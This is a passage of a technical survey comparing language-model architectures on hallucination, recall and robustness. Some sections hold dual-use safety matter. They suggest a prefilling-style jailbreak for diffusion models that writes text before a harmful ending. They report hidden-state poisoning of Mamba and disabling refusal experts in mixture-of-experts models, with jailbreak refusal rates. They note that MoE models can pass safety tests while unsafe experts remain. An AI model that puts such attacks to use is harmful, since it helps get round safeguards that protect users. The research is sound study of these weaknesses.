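In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with decoder-only models using the Ettin suite, a set of unusually well-matched pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same layers and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in their training objective and in whether attention can reach later tokens.

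The results largely fit the prediction. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. Decoders did much better on average at generative tasks, including trivia questions. One exception was ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions usually grouped with the generative tasks, where the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 35.6% and the decoder scored 33.6%.

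Weller and colleagues also continued training the finished models with the opposite objective, for up to 50 billion tokens, but the first objective still affected the results. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the original decoder solved 32.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while an encoder retrained as a decoder solved 18.9%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the retrained encoder scored 37.0% and the original decoder scored 27.0%. Two models that both generate text from left to right can therefore fail differently because they were first trained with different objectives.

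*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares decoder-only models with encoder-decoders, in which an encoder reads the input and a separate decoder writes the answer. The team trained both kinds at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.6 trillion tokens of text. The two kinds are less closely matched than Ettin's, because the encoder-decoders read the first half of each passage and learned to predict only the second half, so they had half as many tokens to predict.

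Before instruction tuning, the encoder-decoders were far worse than the decoder-only models at tasks presented with few or no examples. After identical tuning, they matched and sometimes beat the decoder-only models. A prediction based on the pretrained models would therefore have been wrong about the tuned ones. Letting the decoder-only models attend to the input in both directions during tuning also improved them greatly, which suggests that much of the encoder-decoders' benefit came from bidirectional attention.

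The averages hide some differences. The tuned encoder-decoders did much better on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool models, and the decoder-only models did better on ARC. The pretrained decoder-only models predicted text steadily up to 4,096 tokens, twice their training length, and then got sharply worse. The encoder-decoders usually predicted shorter texts less well than the decoder-only models did, but got worse more gradually beyond that point.

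A third study, *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025), makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, such as "Batman is kind" and "kind and generous imply helpful". These puzzles test logical deduction, which the researchers treat as the core of causal reasoning. They fine-tuned four models on puzzles of up to seven steps, then tested them on puzzles of up to eleven steps, both in English and with random strings such as "a#d}" in place of the descriptive words.

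| Fine-tuned model | Type | English words | Random strings | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Encoder | 71% | 61% | 10 |
| BART-Base | Encoder-decoder | 74% | 55% | 19 |
| Flan-T5-Base | Encoder-decoder | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder-only | 73% | 53% | 20 |

Guessing would score about 50%. Roy and colleagues conclude that models with encoders generalise more robustly than decoder-only ones, but the two encoder-decoders lost about as much accuracy as Qwen3. Only BERT stands out, and its lead depends on the measure. By AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate true conclusions from false ones, BERT and Qwen3 tied at 0.60 on the random strings. The four models also differ in size, pretraining data and tokenizer. Among the larger models tested without fine-tuning, GPT-5 scored 100% on both versions, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% on English words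 and about 65% on random strings. A decoder-only design therefore doesn't prevent a model from solving the puzzles, although GPT-5 took far longer than the small models.

These three comparisons mostly measure capability. The exceptions are the random strings, which test one kind of robustness, and a measure of bias from Weller and colleagues, whose encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than their decoders, though both favoured male ones. None of the three includes a hallucination rate or an attack success rate. A tester therefore has reason to expect differences in reading, writing and long inputs, but hardly any basis for predicting which architecture will hallucinate more or be easier to jailbreak.

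### Hallucination in diffusion models

In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) measured hallucination in two pairs of pretrained models without instruction tuning. The first pair was LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B, which have similar architectures and sizes, and the second was Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Guo and Tan asked models 5,000 short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia and asked about 2,000 invented names of species and medicines. A language model judged the answers. In a check of 100 answers to the Wikipedia questions, its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. Guo and Tan's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempted, so it excludes refusals.

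| Measure | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | LLaMA-3-8B | Dream-7B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 95.13% | 85.94% | 92.54% | 89.06% |
| Refused, of all questions | 21.40% | 28.72% | 26.96% | 18.12% |
| Correct, of all questions | 3.92% | 10.30% | 6.04% | 9.06% |
| Treated an invented name as real | 87.10% | 73.35% | 98.50% | 94.05% |

In longer passages, a smaller share of the diffusion models' claims was also supported, at 27.1% against 40.8% for the left-to-right model in the first pair and 34.5% against 37.6% in the second.

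As in the reversal experiments, Dream and Qwen2.5 are the better-controlled pair, because Dream started with Qwen2.5's weights and knowledge, while LLaDA and LLaMA-3 learned from different data. If LLaDA's training text contained fewer of the relevant facts, it would hallucinate more whatever its objective. The gap in hallucination rate is 9.2 percentage points between LLaDA and LLaMA-3 and 3.5 between Dream and Qwen2.5. The smaller gap is the better estimate of how much diffusion adds, but some of it may come from knowledge damaged when Qwen2.5 was retrained into Dream.

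Counting refusals also reverses the result for the second pair. Dream was less reliable than Qwen2.5 when it answered, but it refused more often, so it answered about 67% of all the questions wrongly, against about 73% for Qwen2.5. In the first pair, LLaDA was worse by both measures, at about 75% against 61%.

Diffusion models also produced strange errors that Guo and Tan attribute to the way they write. The researchers identified three types:

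- Premature termination: the reply stops abruptly or breaks off into misplaced separators. Asked about an invented medicine, one model wrote that it treats "otototototototitis" and stopped.
- Incomplete denoising: the reply contains empty or repetitive filler. One ended "had a crew of" and gave no number.
- Context intrusion: the reply jumps to an unrelated subject. One model answered a question about a mushroom and went on to explain how to find the area of a triangle.

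People labelled 200 faulty replies by type of failure, giving some more than one label. Among LLaDA's faulty replies, 18% showed premature termination, 60% incomplete denoising and 38% context intrusion. For Dream, the figures were 13%, 44% and 58%. These percentages show which type of failure is most common among faulty replies, but not how often a diffusion model's reply is faulty.

The difference between LLaDA and Dream is consistent with how each chooses which position to fill next. LLaDA fills the positions it is most confident about, which usually come right after the text it has already written, so it writes almost from left to right. Dream jumps around more. In one example, it had placed the word "Park" while most of the words before it were still blank. If a word placed early belongs to another subject, it can pull the rest of the reply towards that subject. But jumping around also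 has a benefit. Dream's long answers improved steadily as the number of steps rose from 128 to 1,024, while LLaDA's stayed the same.

Guo and Tan acknowledge that their setup may exaggerate the errors. They had the models fill in blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, longer than the models were trained to handle. They also did not test newer methods that let a diffusion model revise words it has already filled in.

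Instruction-tuned models gave mixed results. LLaDA's tuned version still had a higher hallucination rate than LLaMA-3's (94.80% against 81.15%), but it accepted fewer invented names (87.10% against 96.30%). LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model made from the left-to-right model Ling-mini-2.0, had almost the same hallucination rate as its parent (89.89% against 90.58%) but accepted far fewer invented names (39.25% against 80.20%). Much of that caution came from stock phrases, and nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals used the wording "As of now, there is no...". Dream's tuned version often declined to discuss medicines at all, so it refused many invented ones without recognising that they were invented. These differences come at least partly from tuning, and they are larger than the 3.5-point difference between the pretrained Dream and Qwen2.5.

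### Diffusion models that describe images

Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked six diffusion models and four left-to-right models to describe 500 photographs, and measured what share of the objects they mentioned were not there. Dream-VL, a diffusion model built on Dream, had the lowest rate at 11.69%, followed by the best left-to-right model, InternVL2.5, at 12.63%. The other diffusion models ranged from 15.13% to 19.75%, so the training objective alone doesn't determine the rate.

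The most closely matched models in the study are Dimple, a diffusion model, and LLaVA-Next, a left-to-right model trained on the same data. Of the objects Dimple mentioned, 19.59% were absent from the image, compared with 14.50% for LLaVA-Next. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the two models scored the same or within two percentage points of each other.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas then made Dimple write from left to right without retraining it. Its rate of absent objects fell to 16.23%, and the share of captions with language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. They conclude that writing order governs fluency and has little effect on hallucination. The result for LaViDa-LLaDA fits that conclusion, as its rate of absent objects fell only from 18.43% to 17.50%. But the change closed about two thirds of the gap in this rate between Dimple and LLaVA-Next, so writing order may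 affect hallucination more in some models than they suggest.

Halving the number of denoising steps for LaViDa-LLaDA raised the share of captions with language errors from 3.0% to 87.6%, but barely changed how often captions mentioned objects absent from the image. Operators can reduce the number of steps to save time, so fluency measured at one setting may be a poor guide to fluency at another.

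The largest weakness appeared in multiple-choice questions about bird species. The researchers reworded the options to change their length while trying to preserve their meaning. The diffusion models scored 9.0% to 42.1% when the correct option was shorter than the others and 87.1% to 96.6% when it was longer. In a version without species names in the options, LaViDa-LLaDA scored 6.4% when the correct option was short. Its guess at the first step matched its final answer 97.3% of the time, so the later steps corrected almost nothing. Left-to-right models also favoured longer options, but typically scored 19% to 51% when the correct one was short. That range overlaps with the diffusion models' scores, so a tester should check any diffusion model for this bias rather than assume it is present.

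Neither of these studies of diffusion models tested jailbreaks. Because such models can fill in text that comes before a given passage, one attack to try is to supply the end of a harmful reply and ask the model to write the beginning, where a refusal would normally go.

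## Do state space and hybrid models forget or invent different things than transformers?

A transformer stores a record of every token it has processed and uses that record to generate each new token. The record grows with the text, so long inputs take more memory and computation. A state space model such as Mamba avoids this growth by storing a state of fixed size. A layer that updates such a state at each token is called a recurrent layer, and a recurrent model has only recurrent layers. The hybrid model Qwen3.5 has one attention layer for every three recurrent layers.

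This difference in memory suggests that recurrent models should have trouble repeating long passages, and transformers should have trouble following a long series of changes. Both predictions have mathematical support.

### A fixed-size state and a growing record

A state space layer holds a list of numbers, h, and updates it at each token:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t represents the current token and h_(t−1) is the state left by the text before it. A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and B_t sets how it adds the current token to that state. The layer computes its output from the state alone, as y_t = C_t h_t, and can't go back to the earlier tokens.

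Suppose the state is a single number, with A_t = 0.9 and B_t = 1. After 50 more tokens, a token's contribution has shrunk to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its original size. With A_t = 1, nothing would fade, but all the contributions would be summed into one number, so a state of 12 could come from 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. In Mamba, A_t and B_t depend on the current token, so the model can learn to leave its state almost unchanged at unimportant words.

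An attention layer instead stores a key k_i and a value v_i for every token. To process a new token, it compares a query q_t with all the keys and mixes the values:

output = Σ w_i v_i, where w_i is proportional to exp(q_t · k_i)

Attention exponentiates the match scores, which makes its look-up precise. If a query scores 8 against one earlier key and 1 against each of two others, the token with the score of 8 gets 99.8% of the weight, whether it is ten tokens back or ten thousand.

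Linear attention leaves out the exponential used in standard attention, so the layer can add all the keys and values into one table of fixed size, S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ. This update never erases old entries, but later designs such as DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet do. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, in a model with about 7 billion parameters, a standard attention layer stores 512 MiB for an input of about 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB however long the input is.

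### How much text a fixed-size state can copy

The limit on copying follows from counting. Suppose a state has 100 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 1,600 bits, so the state can take 2^1,600 different values. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2^16, there are 2^1,600 possible texts of 100 tokens, and each could in principle leave a different state. But there are 2^1,616 possible texts of 101 tokens. Many of them must leave the same state, and the model will then produce the same copy for all of them. It can copy at most one in 65,536 of these texts correctly. In general,

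longest text the model can always copy = bits in the state / bits per token

Jelassi and colleagues used this reasoning to prove their limit, assuming only that the state doesn't grow with the text. The limit is for arbitrary strings of tokens, and ordinary prose takes fewer bits to store because much of it is predictable.

The limit is too high to be much use for real models. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has a state of about 553,000 numbers, so by this arithmetic it might copy that many tokens. Trained layers hold far less. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to read pairs of random tokens and give the second token when shown the first. The models learned about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. At 16 bits per number, that is 512 bits of state per pair, although identifying one of 4,096 possible answers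 takes only 12 bits.

This ratio changed little when Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the number of parameters but kept the state the same size. With a larger vocabulary, it was about one pair for every 36 numbers in the state. From that they predicted that a single layer the size of those in their language models could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers on 4,096 pairs at a time. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. The size of the state therefore predicted the failure rate fairly well, but only for layers trained on this one task.

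### Why transformers struggle to track changes

Suppose someone puts five objects under five cups and swaps the cups two at a time. To know where an object ends up, a model has to apply the swaps in order. Programs that swap the values of variables pose the same problem, and so does chess when the moves are given without the board.

A suitable recurrent layer can keep the current arrangement in its state and change it at each swap. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid can, at their strongest setting, multiply the state by I − 2kkᵀ, where k is a direction of length 1. Take a state with two numbers, 3 and 7, and let k = (1, −1)/√2. The part of the state that lies along k is (−2, 2). Subtracting it twice swaps the numbers, while subtracting it once averages them:

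(3, 7) − 2 × (−2, 2) = (7, 3)

(3, 7) − (−2, 2) = (5, 5)

Some versions of Gated DeltaNet, including the one in Qwen3.5, lack the factor of 2 and so can't make this exact swap. Mamba can't either, because it can only rescale each number in its state separately. In theory, plain Mamba has the same limit on tracking changes as a transformer. So knowing only that a model is a state space model isn't enough to predict that it will track changes better than a transformer.

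A transformer has trouble because an attention layer takes a weighted average over all the swaps at once, and such an average isn't fully sensitive to their order. The model could use one layer for each swap, but it would then need more layers for longer lists. The formal result, as Merrill and colleagues set it out, rests on four assumptions:

- The number of layers is fixed, while the input can be of any length.
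- The precision of the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
- The model answers immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.
- Two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Circuits of fixed depth can solve those in TC⁰, and circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve those in NC¹.

Most researchers believe the last assumption, but nobody has proved it. Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if a transformer could do it for lists of any length, the two classes would be the same. The result doesn't establish how many swaps a particular transformer can follow, and it doesn't apply to a model that writes down the arrangement after each swap.

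Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on these tasks. As the number of swaps grew, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. When the models had to look up one entry in a long list of bits, the transformer and the hybrid stayed perfect and the recurrent model got worse. Only the hybrid remained accurate when the task required both following swaps among several positions and then looking up the entry at one of them.

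### Rare facts and altered proverbs

Both predictions concern how a model uses the text it is given, not the facts stored in its weights, so they don't predict which architecture will invent more false facts. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues compared transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on 20 tasks that test factuality or faithfulness in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (2024). The models ranged from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Neither transformers nor the other models hallucinated more overall, but the two groups seemed to differ on two tasks.

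PopQA asks about uncommon facts and requires the answer to match the key exactly. MemoTrap asks a model to complete a well-known proverb with a different ending. A prompt might, for example, ask for a version of "a stitch in time saves nine" that ends in "money". A model that writes "nine" anyway has followed its memory rather than the instruction. The table gives the scores on these two tasks and on two other sets of factual questions (higher is better):

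| Model | Type | PopQA | MemoTrap | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba-7B | Recurrent | 0.7 | 58.8 | 26.0 | 64.1 |
| Falcon-7B | Transformer | 17.5 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 58.7 |
| Jamba | Hybrid | 0.4 | 69.3 | 25.6 | 58.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Transformer | 31.9 | 36.1 | 37.4 | 79.2 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | Hybrid | 16.0 | 42.4 | 24.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | Transformer | 21.3 | 34.4 | 28.7 | 66.3 |
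| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrent | 11.9 | 47.3 | 10.5 | 36.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 6.0 | 51.0 | 8.0 | 27.4 |

In the first three pairs, the transformer did better on rare facts and worse on altered proverbs. Huang and colleagues suggest that attention works like a retrieval system and encourages a model to memorise, while recurrent layers encourage it to follow the text it has just read. They point out that a crowded state is unlikely to explain the PopQA scores, because the questions are very short.

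The scores near zero are suspicious, though. FalconMamba beat Falcon on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so it doesn't lack factual knowledge in general. Rare facts are harder, but it would be odd for a model to have learned more ordinary trivia than Falcon and almost nothing about the subjects of PopQA. Jamba answered 58.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 0.4% of PopQA's.

The format of the answers may explain part of this. The prompts for Natural Questions and TriviaQA included at least eight worked examples, which show a model how to phrase its answer, while Huang and colleagues list none for PopQA. With exact matching, a model that gives the correct name inside a sentence gets no credit. Even among the transformers, PopQA scores seem to reflect more than knowledge. After instruction tuning, LLaMA2-70B fell from 31.9 to 13.0 on PopQA but only from 80.1 to 73.8 on TriviaQA, and Gemma-2B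 fell from 13.6 to 2.8 on PopQA. Tuning is unlikely to have erased most of the rare facts these models knew. Someone would have to read the answers marked wrong to find out how many were false and how many were only in the wrong format.

This doubt doesn't apply to RecurrentGemma, whose scores are well above zero, but its gap on PopQA is much smaller. In the last pair, Mamba and Pythia, both results are reversed. These two models have the same number of parameters and were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, so they are a closer match than Jamba and Mixtral. Huang and colleagues think that 300 billion tokens may be too few for the pattern to appear, since the other models were trained on more than a trillion. The pattern may also come from differences in training between the larger models.

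MemoTrap also has a weakness, because a model that doesn't know a proverb can't be misled by it. Pythia-160M answered only 0.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but scored 72.4 on MemoTrap, higher than Jamba. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for FalconMamba's good score, because FalconMamba did well on trivia. Its score is therefore some evidence that recurrent layers make a model less likely to override an instruction with something it has memorised.

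One comparison better fits the prediction about copying. Huang and colleagues tested two Mamba-2 models of 2.7 billion parameters, one of which also had attention layers. On reading comprehension, where the answers depend on details in the text, the model with attention scored 36.8 and the one without it scored 27.9. On questions without a supporting text, the model with attention scored lower (19.6 against 22.8).

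### A smaller gain from instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning improved faithfulness in most transformers but not in the other models. Changes in the transformers' average scores on the faithfulness tasks ranged from −0.7 points for Falcon-7B to +13.0 for Gemma2-27B. FalconMamba and the two RecurrentGemma models each lost less than 0.3 points. Jamba lost 6.9, but its tuned version was a later release, Jamba 1.5 Mini, so tuning may not be the only difference.

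Because each developer had tuned its models differently, Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on LLaMA3-8B. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers to predict text. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to random values and trained those. They then gave every version the same instruction tuning.

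| Version of LLaMA3-8B | Faithfulness before tuning | Faithfulness after | Questions without a text, before | Questions without a text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of attention layers reset | 31.4 | 35.7 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.8 |
| 50% of attention layers reset | 30.3 | 34.8 | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 33.9 |

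The versions with Mamba layers gained almost nothing from tuning, as Huang and colleagues had expected. But they started about 4 points higher, and after tuning the two kinds of model were almost equally faithful, so a tester would see little difference between the finished models. The attention layers may have needed more training to recover from the reset, and instruction tuning provided it.

The experiment does not support the idea that recurrent layers make a model worse at recalling facts. With half the layers changed, the version with Mamba did slightly better than the one with reset attention on questions without a text. But Huang and colleagues report only averages for groups of tasks here, which could hide a loss on PopQA. All the versions also kept most of the original model's weights, where many of the facts are presumably stored.

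### A hybrid and a transformer trained nearly alike

Olmo Hybrid provides a much larger matched comparison. Merrill and colleagues trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens, following the recipe of an existing transformer, Olmo 3 7B, as closely as they could. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and the transformer 6.8 billion. The later stages of training match less well, because the hybrid used larger batches and slightly different data.

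Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid differ less in memory than you might expect from their names. In Olmo 3, only a quarter of the layers can attend to the whole input, and the rest attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the long-range attention layers and replaces the short-range ones with Gated DeltaNet. Its attention layers still store keys and values for every token, so the limit on copying from a fixed-size memory doesn't apply to it.

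Neither long-input tests nor general question answering showed anything like the collapse on PopQA. On RULER, a standard set of long-input tests, the hybrid did worse at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) and better at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). Merrill and colleagues highlight a larger gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but they got it only after removing the hybrid's method of encoding word positions, and they give no score for Olmo 3 with the same change. On general question answering, the hybrid was slightly behind after pretraining (66.8 against 68.5) and slightly ahead after the next stage (73.6 against 71.3).

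*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, June 2026) compared the probabilities that a transformer and a hybrid gave to each token of the same texts, looking for a difference in how they fail. A model's penalty for a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token and the logarithm is natural. On average, the hybrid's penalty was lower than the transformer's by 0.0384 nats for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and by 0.0238 nats for function words, such as "the" and "of".

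These differences are small. A gap of 0.0384 nats means the hybrid gave the correct word a probability about 3.9% higher in relative terms, since e^0.0384 is 1.039. If the transformer gave a word a probability of 50%, the hybrid would typically give it 52% if it were a content word and 51.2% if it were a function word. A shift of this size rarely changes which word a model ranks as most likely, so we can infer little from it about how often either model makes a mistake.

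The pattern of the hybrid's advantage across tokens is more informative than its size. The advantage almost disappeared when a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text, as theory predicts, because both models can look the phrase up with attention. It was also smaller for closing brackets, which only have to match something earlier in the text, than for opening ones.

Li and Merrill then wrote artificial tests with up to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the question that depended on it. The transformer was better at closing brackets at every distance. The hybrid was better at recalling which of two people or things had a given attribute, and at some distances the transformer did worse than guessing. The models do make different errors, but the theory doesn't fully explain why, because the clue was still in the input and attention could in principle have retrieved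 it.

Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of who and what a text is about. When Merrill and colleagues trained smaller hybrids without the factor of 2 that allows exact swaps, those models improved with size about as well as the others, which is evidence against linking the hybrid's advantage too closely to the theory.

A purely recurrent model shows the weakness in copying much more clearly. Li and Merrill compared three models of about 1 billion parameters trained on the same data: a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent model with only Gated DeltaNet layers. Late in training, the recurrent model and the transformer had about the same average penalty. But on tokens that completed a repeated phrase of five tokens, the recurrent model's penalty was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of either model with attention. If those models gave the correct token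 a probability of 90%, the recurrent model would typically give it 74% to 81%.

### How much of the recall gap comes from training

A fixed-size state might cause poor recall because it is too small, or because ordinary training doesn't teach the model to use it well. In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto reported evidence that training is a large part of the problem. They trained language models of about 340 million parameters, one with standard attention and the others with four kinds of linear attention.

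The models with linear attention predicted most tokens about as well as the transformer. They were 0.12 to 0.22 nats worse at completing rare pairs of words that had already appeared in the text. Such pairs accounted for only 1.7% of the tokens, so poor recall of them increases the training loss only slightly.

Lindqvist and Orvieto next gave the transformer and the DeltaNet model a passage followed by a copy of it, and measured how well they predicted each token of the copy. At 2,048 tokens, the transformer got 95.4% right and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet got about half right, which is about how well it did without seeing the passage first. After training on copying, it got 99.8% right at that length. Training did not change the size of the state, so lack of space can't have caused the original failure.

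Training only on copying made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so Lindqvist and Orvieto tried a milder change. During the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave extra weight to tokens that a model could predict better by using distant text. The architecture and the amount of training text stayed the same. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across the four kinds of linear attention. For rare pairs at long distances, all four models matched the transformer trained normally.

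The change made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. It also improved transformers, so the experiment doesn't show that the architectures are equal when both receive the better training. Better prediction of single tokens didn't always produce complete correct answers either. In a test of finding details in long texts, one of the models, trained with both changes from the start, predicted 98.1% of the tokens correctly when it was given the correct preceding tokens. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it succeeded 54.4% of the time.

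A tester could easily miss the gap in recall by asking ordinary questions. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one and checked whether the models gave the new answer. When they asked the original question, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and the best model with linear attention 14.4%. When they instead gave the four words immediately before the answer, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%. Asking a model to continue an exact phrase or return a pasted list therefore tests this weakness better than asking what a document means.

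### What each kind of layer does in a hybrid

If a hybrid's attention layers do all the recalling, its small state shouldn't limit what it can look up. In September 2026, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested this by deleting part of a model's memory. They had a hybrid read a text, erased either the attention record or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B:

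| Task | Whole memory | Attention record only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a short dictionary | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Keep to a persona described earlier | 69% | 14% | 49% |

Without the attention record, the model couldn't look up a single item. Dictionary size can't be the reason, since the dictionaries had only 15 to 30 entries and purely recurrent models recall at least some items on tasks like these. The hybrid seems to have learned to use attention for exact look-up and its recurrent state for the manner of its reply. Olmo Hybrid showed the same pattern, scoring 0% on both look-up tasks with the recurrent state alone. The division was less clear in some models. Falcon-H1-34B, for example, kept to its persona better with the attention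 record than with the recurrent state.

Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in a situation that never occurred in training, which could have exaggerated the effect. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention record from one text with the recurrent state from another. Qwen3.5-4B then took its facts from the first text and its language from the second every time, and Falcon-H1-34B did so about 71% of the time.

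One test by Afendulev and colleagues produced invented memories. They gave the models a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and then asked whether "sleep" was on it. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 87% of the related words that were missing from the list, but for only 10% of the unrelated ones. Its state seems to have kept the general subject of the list but not the exact words. With its whole memory, it made no such errors, and neither did any of the other hybrids in this test. A purely recurrent model might make these errors, but the researchers didn't test one.

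Recurrent layers still matter for look-up, because they help determine what the attention layers look for. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They copied the output of one block of recurrent layers, at the last token, from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases. Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less in all the models they tested, even with every attention layer intact. This is weaker evidence about look-up, because removing the first block of recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B also ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

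*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that an attacker can make Mamba lose information held in its state. Comparing Mamba with the transformer matched to it in size and training data can't show how much of this weakness comes from the architecture, because that transformer scored near chance even on clean input (0.033, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

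## Does splitting a model into experts create failures of its own?

A mixture of experts keeps attention but replaces the small network in each transformer block with many, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses at any one step. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in several of the studies below, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. It has 30.5 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for each token.

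### How a router chooses

For each token x, the router computes a score s_i for every expert i and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The layer then mixes their outputs:

output = Σ g_i E_i(x), where g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and both sums cover only the chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and uses the top two. It picks A and B and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If A outputs 10 and B outputs 2, the result is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 2, or about 7.8. C contributes nothing, although it scored almost as high as B. If a small change in the wording raises C's score to 1.1, C replaces B, a switch that can't happen in a dense layer. The weights become 0.71 and 0.29, and if C outputs −20, the result falls to 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 20, or about 1.3.

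Researchers suspect that this design causes three weaknesses:

- Concentrated refusals: training on a token adjusts only the experts that the router chose for it. The ability to refuse may therefore sit in the few experts that refusal training reached, and a request that takes another route may get an answer.
- Bad routing: the training penalty depends only on the experts that ran, so training never measures whether C would have done better than B.
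- Interference within a batch: servers process many texts at once. If the software limits how many tokens an expert can take, a token may lose its expert because of what other people sent.

### Refusals that depend on a few experts

In *SAFEX*, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested how much refusals depend on a few experts. They compared how active each expert was on different kinds of request, then disabled the few that seemed to control refusals. They also measured how often the intact models refused jailbreak versions of the requests.

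| Model | Experts disabled | Refused, intact | Refused, experts disabled | Refused under jailbreaks, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The 12 experts disabled in Qwen3-30B-A3B are 0.2% of its 6,144 experts. Which experts were disabled mattered more than how many, since disabling 15 chosen by a less careful method cut refusals by only 7 points. But each model still refused most of the requests it had refused before, so these experts account for only part of its refusals. Disabling an expert also requires control of the model's weights, which chat users don't have.

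Some concentration is to be expected in expert models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a five-layer expert model with a similar dense model trained on the same data, and found that the expert model had learned fewer but more specific internal features. Refusal can also be concentrated in dense models. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a small set of attention components that support refusal in the dense model Qwen3-4B. Removing them weakened the internal signs of refusal more than removing random components did. Finding a fragile part in an expert model therefore doesn't show that the model is less safe than a dense one.

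Lai and colleagues make that stronger claim, based on a comparison with Qwen3-32B, a dense model. The two models refused plain harmful requests about equally often (93.6% and 92.6%), but under jailbreaks the expert model's refusal rate fell by 48.4 points and the dense model's by 27.8. These two models do differ, but the dense one uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so a dense model with 3 billion parameters might have done just as badly.

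### Repairing the experts

Liang, Wang and colleagues argued in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (February 2026) that ordinary safety training can make unsafe experts harder to detect. If the router learns to send dangerous requests to experts that already refuse them, the model passes its safety tests while the other experts remain as unsafe as before.

The RASA method alternates between two steps. One keeps the routing fixed and teaches refusal to the experts that successful jailbreaks rely on. The other keeps the experts fixed and trains the router to treat a disguised request like the same request in plain form.

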